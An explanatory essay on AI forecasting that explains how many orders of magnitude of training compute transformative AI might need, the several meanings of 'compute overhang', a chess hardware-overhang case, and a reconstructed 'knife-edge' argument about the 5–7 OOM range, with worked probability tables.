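# Compute overhang and the knife-edge argument about how much more compute AGI needs

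## What does it mean to say that AGI is some orders of magnitude of compute away?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. People who forecast advanced AI often use it to measure how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, where AGI is roughly AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. They ask how much larger than some known training run a new one would have to be to produce AGI using only methods already known. They give the answer in orders of magnitude, so "five orders of magnitude away" means that a run 100,000 times as large would be enough. The answer bears on timing because a company can buy a larger run but can't schedule the discovery of a new method.

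### Operations and factors of ten

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so successive increases can be added. A run that grows by 3 OOMs (1,000 times) and then by another 2 OOMs (100 times) is 5 OOMs (100,000 times) larger. Doubling a run adds about 0.3 OOMs, and half an OOM is a factor of a little over 3.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a machine's speed in operations per second. A computer that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^20 in a day, an amount that *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay on when advanced AI might arrive, calls a petaflop-day. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken the same computer ten years.

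A rule of thumb gives nearly the same figure. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) on each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23. OpenAI didn't publish these details for GPT-4, released in 2023, so outsiders have to estimate its training compute. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as a 10,000-fold scale-up over GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 64 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.8 OOMs more.

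### What would count as getting there

How many orders of magnitude away AGI is depends on how it is defined, and definitions differ. In its 2023 roadmap, OpenAI used the term for "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, requires AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and he lets many systems working together qualify. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that the usual definition, a system that can do everything a human can, is too vague to forecast, since it leaves open whether the system must beat the best person, the top tenth or the median. A collection of narrow programs might also change the world before any single general system exists.

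This is why there is a second term, transformative AI (TAI), for AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts made the term common, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the definition deliberately specifies only the impact, and granted that this makes TAI hard to picture. To have something she could estimate, she used a proxy, the computation needed to train one model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere. The proxy covers a single training run and leaves out the failed experiments before it and the computers that would run the copies afterwards.

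*The case for AGI by 2030* calls the placing of the AGI line "ultimately arbitrary" and focuses more on whether models can speed up AI research. Davidson's estimates suggest that moving the line could change the training effort needed by several OOMs. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times (4 OOMs) the training effort of AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, though even the weaker system would be startling. Two forecasters could agree about every technical fact and still give answers that far apart because one of them has the weaker system in mind.

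### Why forecasters count compute

Progress in deep learning depends on compute, data and algorithms, and compute is the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI points out that AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 used amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980, and that simple methods have repeatedly started to work once computation got cheap enough. Scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to many training runs, give more exact evidence of compute's importance. They relate a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, to the model's size and the amount of training data, and so to compute. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, with diminishing returns. If developers divide their compute well, parameters and data grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute requires only about 10 times the data. Epoch AI therefore expects compute to run short before data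 does, at least for work that consists of handling information.

But loss is only loosely tied to ability. A scaling law can predict the loss of a model trained on 10^28 FLOP, but not whether that model could run a laboratory. Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly as models grow. Epoch AI gives the example of a number sequence generated by a fixed rule, which a model cannot continue until it has learned the rule and can then continue perfectly. Epoch AI expects performance on valuable work to improve more smoothly, since most jobs draw on many skills and an average over many tasks rises smoothly even if performance on single tasks jumps. Broad benchmarks support this fairly well, but Epoch AI concedes that the data do not exist for most tasks in the economy. Developers have also put more and more compute into reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, and into letting a finished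 model work longer on its answers. The scaling laws for text prediction do not cover either use of compute.

Forecasters can't read the compute needed for AGI off a curve, so they have to estimate it by other means, such as comparisons with the human brain. Davidson calls this estimate the most subjective part of the exercise.

### The requirement and its baseline

Call the quantity that they are estimating the requirement, R. It is the number of OOMs of training compute beyond a stated baseline run that TAI would need with the algorithms of the baseline year. In symbols,

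R = log10(F / B),

where B is the compute of the baseline run and F is the compute of the smallest run that would produce TAI with those algorithms. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, called F the "2020 training computation requirements" and built her forecast on a probability distribution over it.

A training run of a given size can be a different number of OOMs away, depending on where the count starts. Suppose that F is 10^35 FLOP, roughly the middle of Cotra's distribution. A run of that size is 11.5 OOMs above GPT-3, which took about 10^23.5 FLOP, but only 9.7 above GPT-4, which took about 10^25.3. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* counts from a round 10^23, which puts the same run 12 OOMs away. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* judged by eye that an estimate was about 10^35 and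 put it 10 OOMs above GPT-4, or five more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

With a requirement this large, a slip of 1.8 OOMs in the baseline is tolerable. With a claim such as "AGI needs 5 to 7 OOMs more", it changes nearly everything:

| Baseline | Training compute (FLOP) | 5 OOMs more | 7 OOMs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.14 × 10^28 | 3.14 × 10^30 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 |

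The two bands overlap only between 2 × 10^30 and 3.14 × 10^30 FLOP, so a person who said "5 to 7" in 2020 and another who said it in 2023, each counting from the newest GPT model, made almost incompatible claims. Where no baseline is given, R means OOMs above GPT-3 with 2020 algorithms.

The choice of year matters as much as the choice of training run. GPT-4 is 9.7 OOMs below 10^35 FLOP, but that would be the requirement counted from GPT-4 only if algorithms had not improved since 2020. If researchers had since learned to get the same result with a tenth of the compute, F would have dropped to 10^34 and R, counted from GPT-4, would be 8.7. Without a fixed year, a requirement of "10 OOMs" could shrink because algorithms improved, even if nobody had changed their view.

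It is less clear what it means to hold the algorithms fixed. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* tries to make this concrete with a thought experiment in which a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. The reader then estimates how likely TAI would be by the end of 2020. To help with the estimate, it describes projects researchers would build. One enlarges the game-playing system AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and trains it on thousands of games, and another tries to evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. Both would take years of engineering beyond scaling up an existing program, and researchers who spend years experimenting with that much compute are likely to find new methods. "The algorithms of 2020" therefore has to mean the ideas of 2020 plus whatever adjustments a competent team would make without a real discovery.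 Forecasters can reasonably disagree about what counts as an adjustment, and the more adjustment they allow, the lower their R will be.

### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Algorithms improve while training runs grow, and forecasters combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the baseline year. Suppose a developer runs 10 times as many chips for the same length of time, with algorithms that need a third as many operations for the same result. Its effective compute is 30 times the baseline, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude higher, with 1 coming from the chips and about 0.5 from the algorithms.

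If R is 5, the developer has covered 1.5 OOMs and has 3.5 to go. In Cotra's model, better algorithms instead lower the requirement while the runs grow. The requirement has then fallen from 5 to 4.5 and the largest run has grown by 1 OOM, which again leaves 3.5. Both methods are sound, but a forecaster who lowers the requirement to account for better algorithms and also credits those algorithms to the training run counts them twice.

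The multiplier is more uncertain than the arithmetic suggests. Researchers have measured much of it on single tasks, especially ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Epoch AI notes that some of the ImageNet gains come from tricks that help with little else, so the measurements probably overstate general progress. Some methods also help only in large runs, so a factor of 3 found in small experiments may not hold at the scale that matters for TAI.

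### When no amount would be enough

All of this assumes that R is finite, which it may not be. Davidson points out that Cotra's framework allows some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* instead treats it as obvious that some amount would be enough, since a neural network can approximate practically any function and developers could always search blindly for a design that works. It concludes that the real disagreement is over whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough, and sets the limit at 10^35 FLOP.

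The appeal to approximation is weaker than it sounds, because the theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it with the available data. Blind search is the better argument, but Cotra estimated that re-running evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, or 17.5 OOMs more than GPT-3. For a forecast measured in decades, it makes little difference whether R is 17.5 or infinite, because TAI has to wait for better algorithms either way. It matters more that the forecast gives such cases some probability. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among her various comparisons with biology and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them put the requirement much too low.

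How soon developers could reach a finite R depends on how much they can still scale up their training runs. *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) distinguishes a "ramp-up" phase, in which runs grow largely because developers spend more on them, from a later phase, when spending has hit its ceiling and growth depends on hardware getting cheaper. While much of the ramp-up is still to come, there is a compute overhang, which *Taboo "compute overhang"* defines as the extent to which the largest runs could quickly be scaled up. As best one can reconstruct it, the knife-edge argument divides the possible values of R into fewer than about 5 OOMs, 5 to 7, and more than 7. On this argument, the middle band is too narrow to contain much of the probability, so TAI is most likely either well within reach of larger training runs or well beyond them until algorithms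 improve.

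## What is a compute overhang?

Some people use "compute overhang", or its older form "hardware overhang", to mean things quite different from the room to enlarge the largest training runs quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who proposed the training-run definition in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several different answers. He thought people should probably define the term every time or avoid it.

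Different meanings of the term can lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI's 2023 roadmap, written by its chief executive Sam Altman, associated shorter timelines with a smaller compute overhang. A commenter in the discussion under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* found this baffling, because if AGI came very soon, developers would still be spending far less than they could, and the overhang would be large. Both can be right because "overhang" can refer to more than one kind of surplus.

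### Hardware that is waiting for software

The older usage comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses hardware overhang in connection with takeoff, the transition from the first human-level AI to far more capable systems. *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is written. Owners could then run the new software on their existing machines, and one powerful system would soon become many.

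Suppose one such system needs 10^15 operations per second and owners could divert machines that together perform 10^21. A million copies could then run almost immediately. If each copy needed 10^20 operations per second, the same machines could run only ten. The second case resembles the alternative AI Impacts describes, in which the software comes before cheap hardware and powerful AI stays expensive and rare for a while.

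*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives a related reason to expect rapid progress: a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. One participant doubted this, thinking that developers had probably used up any such overhang already and that it could happen only once. The objection is fair, because if hardware is cheap and makes AI better, developers have every reason to buy a lot of it before they reach human level, and hardware they already have can't cause a sudden jump later.

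### Larger runs that nobody has tried

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher writing soon after the release of GPT-3, uses the term for a different situation, in which people could have built TAI for quite some time but haven't because nobody realised it was possible. This kind of overhang is naturally measured in years. Suppose that TAI takes 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and that a company first tries a run of that size six years after one could first pay for it. The overhang lasts those six years and ends when the run unexpectedly produces TAI.

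Jones feared that the world was in such a period. He argued that technology companies' budgets could support runs 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 (2 to 3 OOMs) in the very near term. That doesn't show that a run of that size would produce TAI, and he left the question open. If a model at 1,000 times GPT-3 were not an obvious challenger to people, he hoped that progress would slow to the pace of hardware. By his own definition, then, there was an overhang only if R was about 3 or less.

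Stein-Perlman's definition doesn't mention TAI, so the ability to scale up by a factor of 100 to 1,000 is an overhang of 2 to 3 OOMs whatever the larger models turn out to do. An overhang in this sense is much easier to estimate, because its size depends on budgets and chips and not on how far away AGI is. It also depends on how much time counts as "quickly". Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a single run 100 times as large would have taken a whole quarter's supply. Given two years, chip makers could expand production and the overhang would be larger.

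There isn't always an overhang of this kind. In his late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom considered a $94 million government supercomputer that performed 3 trillion operations per second. He concluded that even massive extra funding would increase computing power only modestly in the short term. GPT-3 was different because it cost so little compared with what large companies could spend.

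But developers may leave an overhang unused. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times as large within months. Nine months later, he conceded in the comments that this was not happening. He still thought that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but it was much harder than he had expected to persuade the people who controlled the money. Even GPT-4, in 2023, fell short of the 100-fold increase.

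### Two routes to AGI before compute runs out

A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggested separating pre-AGI from post-AGI overhangs. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that developers could find an algorithm that reaches AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest attainable size.

Current algorithms may already be good enough that AGI needs only a larger training run, one that would take less effort than a Manhattan Project. The commenter counts obvious adjustments that require no special insight as part of current algorithms, as in the definition of R. If a maximal project could add 5 OOMs to today's largest run and AGI needs 3, developers reach AGI with 2 OOMs to spare.

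Or current algorithms may fall short, but researchers have a realistic chance of finding an insight that makes up the difference. Suppose that AGI needs 8 OOMs more compute with today's methods. A maximal project that can add only 5 would fail. If somebody then finds a method that needs 100,000 times less compute, the requirement drops from 8 OOMs to 3, and the project that was hopeless last year is suddenly well within reach. In both cases the condition is

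N − g < H,

where N is the number of OOMs that AGI needs beyond today's largest run with today's algorithms, g is the number that the new insight saves, and H is the headroom, the number that developers could add within a few years. When current algorithms are already enough, g is zero.

The probability of a large overhang through an insight is much harder to estimate, because g depends on a discovery that nobody has made. The insight would also have to reduce the compute needed in a sudden jump. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on studies which find that the compute needed for a given benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a saving of 5 OOMs takes 12 to 22 years, and developers might well have used up their headroom by then. The commenter who was puzzled by Altman's remark in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* also linked a large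 overhang to a jump in algorithms, and had the impression that many people were fairly confident that algorithms don't improve in jumps. If those people are right, a large pre-AGI overhang is likely only when current methods are already nearly good enough.

### What is left over once AGI exists

The first AGI will probably use algorithms far from the best possible. The post-AGI overhang is the room for improvement that this leaves. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* first described it as a difference in compute, then as a difference in intelligence, meaning how much more capable a better design would be with the same training compute as the first AGI.

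For example, the first AGI might take 10^30 FLOP to train, and copies of it might then help researchers find algorithms that are 1,000 times as efficient. Developers could then match the first AGI with 10^27 FLOP, or use 10^30 again to train a system that would have taken 10^33 with the old algorithms. The gain is three orders of magnitude of effective compute either way, but nobody knows how to convert that into an amount of intelligence. Altman's remark is easy to understand on this definition, because an AGI that arrives sooner has probably used less compute, which leaves less for improved algorithms to exploit.

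Neural networks create another surplus because training them takes far more compute than running them. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so the compute that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens would be enough for it to write about 900 billion. If the training took a month, the same machines could in principle then run about 34,000 copies at once, each writing ten tokens a second. In practice the number would be lower, because running a model usually uses the chips less efficiently.

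The writer Gwern Branwen called this the "neural net overhang" in a comment on Jones's post, and wrote that training a powerful network takes millions of times as much compute as running it. Anyone with the hardware to train an AGI therefore has the hardware to run many copies. Another commenter found the gap reassuring, since a system that takes so much compute to train can't quickly retrain itself. Branwen answered that it often wouldn't have to, because a trained network can pick up a new task from a few examples, and its developers can use it to train much smaller networks that do similar work.

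This surplus doesn't depend on idle machines elsewhere in the world, so the first powerful AI is less likely to be rare. But the surplus shrinks if the model has to reason at length for each answer. If every useful token took 1,000 tokens of reasoning, those 34,000 copies would produce only as much as 34 copies that didn't need to reason.

### How large the overhang was in chess

It is hard to know how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms until someone finds those algorithms. In chess, we can check in hindsight. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using algorithms that are fairly simple by today's standards. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong user hippke, estimates how little hardware a modern program would have needed to do the same.

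Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played slower versions of itself and older programs, which served to calibrate the ratings. To imitate a slower computer, hippke reduced the number of positions the program could examine during a game. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each number of positions to a processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and to the approximate year when such processors were common.

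On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 3400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2850 when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 486 processor introduced in 1994 runs at 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue won, if the program had existed. Hippke puts the largest gap between old and new programs at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The lower figure fits better, since doubling every 18 months for ten years gives a factor of about 100. Hippke thinks the compute estimates are off by less than 50%, and an error that small hardly matters for a gap this size.

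So hardware can be good enough for years before the software is. But the gap was smaller on very slow machines, which can't do much with any algorithm, and hippke guessed that further improvements would not widen it beyond three orders of magnitude. The neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and some of the larger networks might not have run on old machines at all. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke also acknowledged giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

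The size of the gap also depends on which program is tested on different hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) proposes two matches. In the first, the new program runs on old hardware, and the tester finds the least compute it needs to beat the old program. In the second, the old program gets increasing amounts of modern hardware until it beats the new one. For example, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware, a saving of 2 OOMs, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware, or 4 OOMs. Programmers design for the machines they have, so a new program is at a disadvantage on an old machine. Hippke's test runs the new program on slow hardware, which is the right direction for measuring an overhang because an overhang concerns what tomorrow's algorithms could do with today's machines.

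It is less clear what chess implies about AGI. A commenter on *Measuring hardware overhang* observed that arithmetic also used to be skilled work, and that a computer needs far less compute to beat people at arithmetic than at chess. There is no reason to expect the same gap for every task. More importantly, hippke measured the compute a finished program needs to play, whereas R is about the compute needed for training. The closest comparison for training is the halving time *GATE* reports, which would yield 2 to 3 OOMs in about 5 to 13 years. Hippke wanted to see similar tests on problems such as speech and image recognition, and thought future algorithms would probably make 2 to 3 OOMs better use of today's hardware. Even if that figure carried over to training, it would only reduce a requirement of 8 OOMs to 5 or 6. In chess, the improvement took roughly two decades of work on the programs.

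### Is the term useful?

Stein-Perlman's friends most commonly defined a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thinks this concept is useless. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim that enough exists is almost uninformative unless it also specifies the algorithms. In 1994, for example, desktop computers were powerful enough for champion-level chess, but this made no difference because the program didn't exist. For forecasting, he says, the important quantities are how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, not the world's total supply.

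A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* replied that the concept becomes useful once it includes the probability of finding efficient algorithms. AGI may be one or a few easy insights away from needing much less compute than the largest runs to date. This goes further than a pre-AGI overhang, which requires only that AGI fit within the largest run someone could attempt. If the largest run so far had taken 10^26 FLOP and an insight cut the compute needed for AGI to 10^23, many more groups could afford to build it, and regulators who monitored only the largest runs could miss it. The commenter admitted that the idea is fuzzy, since even if we knew every possible AGI design, we wouldn't know how long researchers would take to find the good ones.

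The reply is a good one, but it replaces a claim about hardware with a forecast about research. Nobody can measure how likely a large insight is in the next five years, and the chess result offers little help because it gives only the total improvement, not the size of each step. Headroom is much easier to estimate. Separating headroom from the chance of an insight also helps show what an argument about overhang depends on, which is often unclear. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) objects that such arguments don't make clear whether an overhang would make a pause in AI development harmful or merely less helpful. For the knife-edge argument, it is simplest to use "overhang" for headroom alone and treat a possible insight as one of the things that could lower the compute requirement.

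## How does the argument divide the probability around the 5–7 range?

The knife-edge argument is that it would be something of a coincidence if R fell between two limits on the size of training runs. The lower limit is the largest run that companies will pay for in the ordinary course of business. The upper limit is the largest run that a maximal project could pay for, and is perhaps 100 times (2 OOMs) higher. A maximal project is the largest effort that a state or a group of companies could mount, on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. R could lie anywhere in a range much wider than 2 OOMs, so it is likely to fall outside the gap.

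No known original source states the argument with the figures 5 and 7, so its baseline, its steps and the reasons for the two figures are reconstructed here and should not be attributed to any particular forecaster. The closest published idea is Gloor's distinction between the ramp-up of spending and the phase after it. He was testing a common objection to restricting compute, that larger training runs now would lead to a slower takeoff later. He pointed out that the objection works only if TAI needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up. If TAI arrives during the ramp-up, larger runs now mostly bring the date forward. Gloor's distinction has a low case and a high case but no middle one, and he gave no number of OOMs or probability for the boundary.

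### The steps of the argument

Suppose that ordinary scaling can add 5 OOMs to GPT-3's compute and a maximal project 7. The argument then goes as follows.

1. If R is below 5, ordinary scaling reaches TAI. An overhang exists already, and at least 2 OOMs of it will be left when TAI arrives.
2. If R is above 7, even a maximal project fails. TAI has to wait until algorithms or hardware improve.
3. If R is between 5 and 7, the size of the project decides the outcome.
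4. Nobody knows R to within a few OOMs, so a reasonable belief about it covers a dozen OOMs or more.
5. A belief that wide puts little probability on a band only 2 OOMs wide.
6. R is therefore probably below 5 or above 7.
7. So TAI will probably arrive with an overhang, either because the headroom is already more than enough or because some later discovery makes it more than enough.

Spending enough to go from 5 OOMs to 7 makes the difference between success and failure only if R falls within that narrow range. If R is 6, a company that stops at 5 OOMs falls short by a factor of 10, while a state that goes to 7 has ten times what it needs. Both succeed if R is 4, and both fail if R is 9, the state by a factor of 100 and the company by a factor of 10,000.

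The upper limit of 7 OOMs may be too high, since the American national project that Epoch AI imagined for the end of 2027 would use only 5.8 OOMs more compute than GPT-3. If that were the most anyone could do, the range would be less than 1 OOM wide and the argument would be stronger.

The sixth step follows from the fourth and fifth, at least for a forecaster whose belief is that wide. The first six steps describe a single year in which the algorithms and the two limits stay fixed. The seventh is a much bigger claim because it concerns the moment when TAI arrives, which could be decades later.

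### How much probability the band receives

A belief about R is a probability distribution. Let F(x) now stand for the probability that R is x or less, and not for an amount of compute as it did earlier. For a smooth distribution, the probability of the middle case is

P(5 ≤ R ≤ 7) = F(7) − F(5).

If the belief is roughly flat across the band, the band gets about twice the probability of a single OOM. Someone who spreads 80% evenly over the 12 OOMs above GPT-3 gives each about 6.7%, so the band gets about 13%.

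The table shows the split for four illustrative beliefs. None of them comes from a published forecast, and the rounded figures don't always add up to 100%.

| Belief about R | Below 5 | 5 to 7 | Above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% spread evenly over 0–12, 20% beyond 12 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 50% spread evenly over 0–12, 50% beyond 12 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Normal, mean 6, standard deviation 3 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
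| Normal, mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 68% | 16% |

The argument requires the 5–7 OOM range to be unlikely, which it is under the even spreads but not under the normal distributions (bell curves). Even with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the range has a probability of about a quarter, which is too high to dismiss as a coincidence. With a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the extra compute needed is more than twice as likely to fall inside the range as outside it.

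For a bell curve centred on 6, the probability of the 5–7 band falls below 20% only when the standard deviation reaches about 4 OOMs, and below 10% only when it reaches about 8. Even a standard deviation of 4 spreads about two-thirds of the probability from 2 to 10 OOMs, a range whose ends differ by a factor of 100 million. A forecaster whose best guess is near the band therefore has to be extremely unsure of that guess before the argument applies.

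The band is also improbable if the best guess is far from it. A bell curve centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 3 gives 4% to the band, 95% to the high case and 1% to the low case. A forecaster with this distribution doesn't need the knife-edge argument, because they already think TAI is far away. The distribution must be wide, or have separate peaks on either side of the band, for the low and high cases both to be serious possibilities with little probability between them.

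The band's width matters more than its exact limits. If the band ran from 4 to 8, it would hold 27% of the probability under the belief with 80% spread evenly and 17% under the one with 50% spread evenly, twice the earlier figures but still well below half. Under the bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, it would hold 50%.

If a maximal project can achieve TAI, R is 7 or less. Under both even spreads, two of those 7 OOMs lie in the band, so there is a 29% chance that ordinary scaling would not have been enough. This is the probability that matters to a government that has decided to pay for a maximal project and wants to know whether success would achieve something that companies couldn't. It is the same for both spreads because the calculation excludes the probability beyond 12.

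### Why anyone should hold so wide a belief

The argument for spreading probability widely is that nobody has measured anything close to R. A forecaster who puts 60% or more of their probability on a few neighbouring OOMs is claiming to know quite precisely how far a method will have to scale before it does something it has never done. They might have good evidence for this, but they have to produce it.

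A related argument is that the distribution should not drop suddenly. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that 12 OOMs would be enough, perhaps because of the enormous projects described in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Most of those projects would also work with 11 OOMs, and many with 10, so the forecaster's confidence should fall gradually as the available compute shrinks. If the probability is spread evenly, confidence falls from 80% at 12 OOMs to 60% at 9 and 40% at 6. Someone could reasonably think it falls faster, but they would need a reason to think it drops suddenly.

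But an even spread is only a first approximation. A more careful forecaster would list the ways developers could produce TAI, estimate how much compute each would take, give each a bell curve and add up the curves. For example, they might put 30% on methods close to today's, centred on 4 OOMs with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 40% on methods that need much more compute, centred on 10 OOMs with a standard deviation of 2. If they keep the remaining 30% for requirements far above 7 OOMs, the split is 23% below the 5–7 range, 9% inside it and 68% above. The range gets little probability because it lies between the two peaks. Moving the first peak from 4 to 6 OOMs nearly doubles the range's probability, to 17%.

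This approach is better than an even spread if the list of methods is complete, but it rarely is. A forecaster who isn't sure the list is complete should spread some probability thinly over all the OOMs. This moves the result back towards the even spreads, which supports the argument.

How a belief should change also depends on the reasons behind it. Suppose someone starts with 50% beyond 12 OOMs, then becomes convinced that 12 would probably be enough and cuts this to 20%. If they spread the freed 30 percentage points over all the other possibilities in proportion, the low case goes from 21% to 33%. But their 21% may rest entirely on a specific hypothesis, such as that language models need only modest scaling, which the new evidence about gigantic runs doesn't affect. Then all 30 points should go between 7 and 12 OOMs, and the split stays at 21%, 8% and 71%. Most forecasters are probably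 somewhere between these extremes, since whatever makes 12 OOMs look sufficient usually makes smaller amounts look slightly more likely to be enough too. Learning that TAI is possible with a vast amount of compute therefore needn't make it much more likely that ordinary scaling will achieve it.

Another problem is that the arithmetic treats R as a single point. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 4 OOMs more compute than AI able to do a fifth of them, a gap twice the width of the band. If the first belief in the table describes the weaker system, there is a 40% probability that this system needs between 1 and 7 OOMs, in which case part of the transition to the stronger system falls in the band. A maximal project is quite unlikely to determine whether one particular kind of AI is possible, but it is considerably more likely to determine how far along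 the transition developers can get.

### What happens if the requirement falls gradually

Even if the band is improbable, it doesn't follow that TAI will arrive with an overhang. R itself never changes, but the compute that developers actually need falls as algorithms improve. After t years it is

R(t) = R − A(t),

where A(t) is the number of OOMs that better algorithms have saved since 2020. Hardware also gets cheaper, so the limits on what companies and states can afford rise.

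Suppose that R is 9, well into the high case, and that algorithms halve the compute needed every year, a pace within the range that GATE reports. The requirement then falls by 0.3 OOMs a year. If chips double the computation available per dollar every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, both limits rise by 0.15 OOMs a year. The gap between the requirement and each limit therefore shrinks by 0.45 OOMs a year. After 4.4 years, the requirement and the upper limit meet at about 7.7, and a maximal project can succeed. Ordinary scaling can succeed only after another 4.4 years, when the requirement and the lower limit meet at about 6.3.

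So even though R started 2 OOMs above the band, the size of the project still decided the outcome for more than four years. The same would happen if R started at 12, except that this period would begin after about 11 years. If change is gradual, a requirement that starts above the band has to pass through it on the way down. The first belief in the table gives only a 13% probability that R starts in the band. But it gives a 67% probability that R starts above 5, and in that case the requirement is in the band at the start or later, unless no amount of compute would be enough.

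TAI could arrive just as it becomes affordable without any coincidence. If developers always do the largest training run that anyone can pay for, they will build TAI as soon as the falling compute requirement meets the rising limit, with no headroom left. The starting value of R changes when this happens but not the amount of headroom.

This is the situation after Gloor's ramp-up. If TAI arrives in that phase through gradual progress, there is no overhang, even though R was far above the band.

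His essay also gives an example of how a requirement can fall below the 5–7 range without a maximal project. In 2023, he had the impression that some researchers saw a significant chance of reaching TAI with a few tweaks to GPT-4's architecture and a few OOMs more compute. If "a few" means three, the run would be 4.8 OOMs larger than GPT-3, which is within reach of ordinary scaling. That figure is based on 2023 algorithms. If algorithmic progress had halved the compute needed in each of the three years since GPT-3, the requirement with 2020 algorithms would have been about 5.7 OOMs. Routine research alone would then have moved the requirement from the middle case in 2020 to the low case by 2023.

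The assumption that developers spend all they can is questionable. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors could in theory pay for several more OOMs, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain. They are likely to scale up in steps instead, releasing a product and seeing what it earns before paying for the next increase. Developers who do this will normally have headroom left. In the example where R is 9, if nobody starts a maximal project, companies build TAI after 8.9 years with 2 OOMs of headroom unused.

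AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also counts headroom that labs aren't allowed to use, so a legal limit or investor caution can sustain an overhang for years while algorithms improve smoothly.

This supports the conclusion that TAI will arrive with an overhang, but not the argument for it. The overhang exists because developers held back, and it would exist whether R was 6, 9 or 12. It may disappear shortly before TAI, because if systems close to TAI are very profitable, investors will have much more reason to pay for the largest run they can. Epoch AI also expects larger increases in compute to lengthen the time between starting a project and releasing a product, so some of the compute investors could afford isn't available quickly.

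### What a sudden insight would change

A defender of the knife-edge argument can reply that algorithms don't have to improve gradually. One large discovery could move the compute requirement from above the 5–7 range to below it, without a period in which only a maximal project could succeed.

Suppose that the requirement is d OOMs above the most that anyone can afford when an insight suddenly saves g OOMs. If g is greater than d, the headroom left over is

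g − d.

If developers were already spending up to the limit, the headroom after an efficiency improvement can't be larger than the improvement itself. After an improvement of 0.3 OOMs, they can train with at most twice the compute TAI needs. An insight has to make training more than 100 times as efficient all at once to skip a band 2 OOMs wide.

Even an insight of that size might land in the band, depending on how far out of reach TAI was beforehand (d). If we consider only jumps that bring TAI within reach, and assume that d was equally likely to be anything from 0 to the size of the jump (g), the chance of skipping the band is (g − 2)/g. That is about 33% for a jump of 3 OOMs, 60% for 5 and 80% for 10. A sudden insight therefore has to be enormous compared with ordinary algorithmic progress to make an overhang likely.

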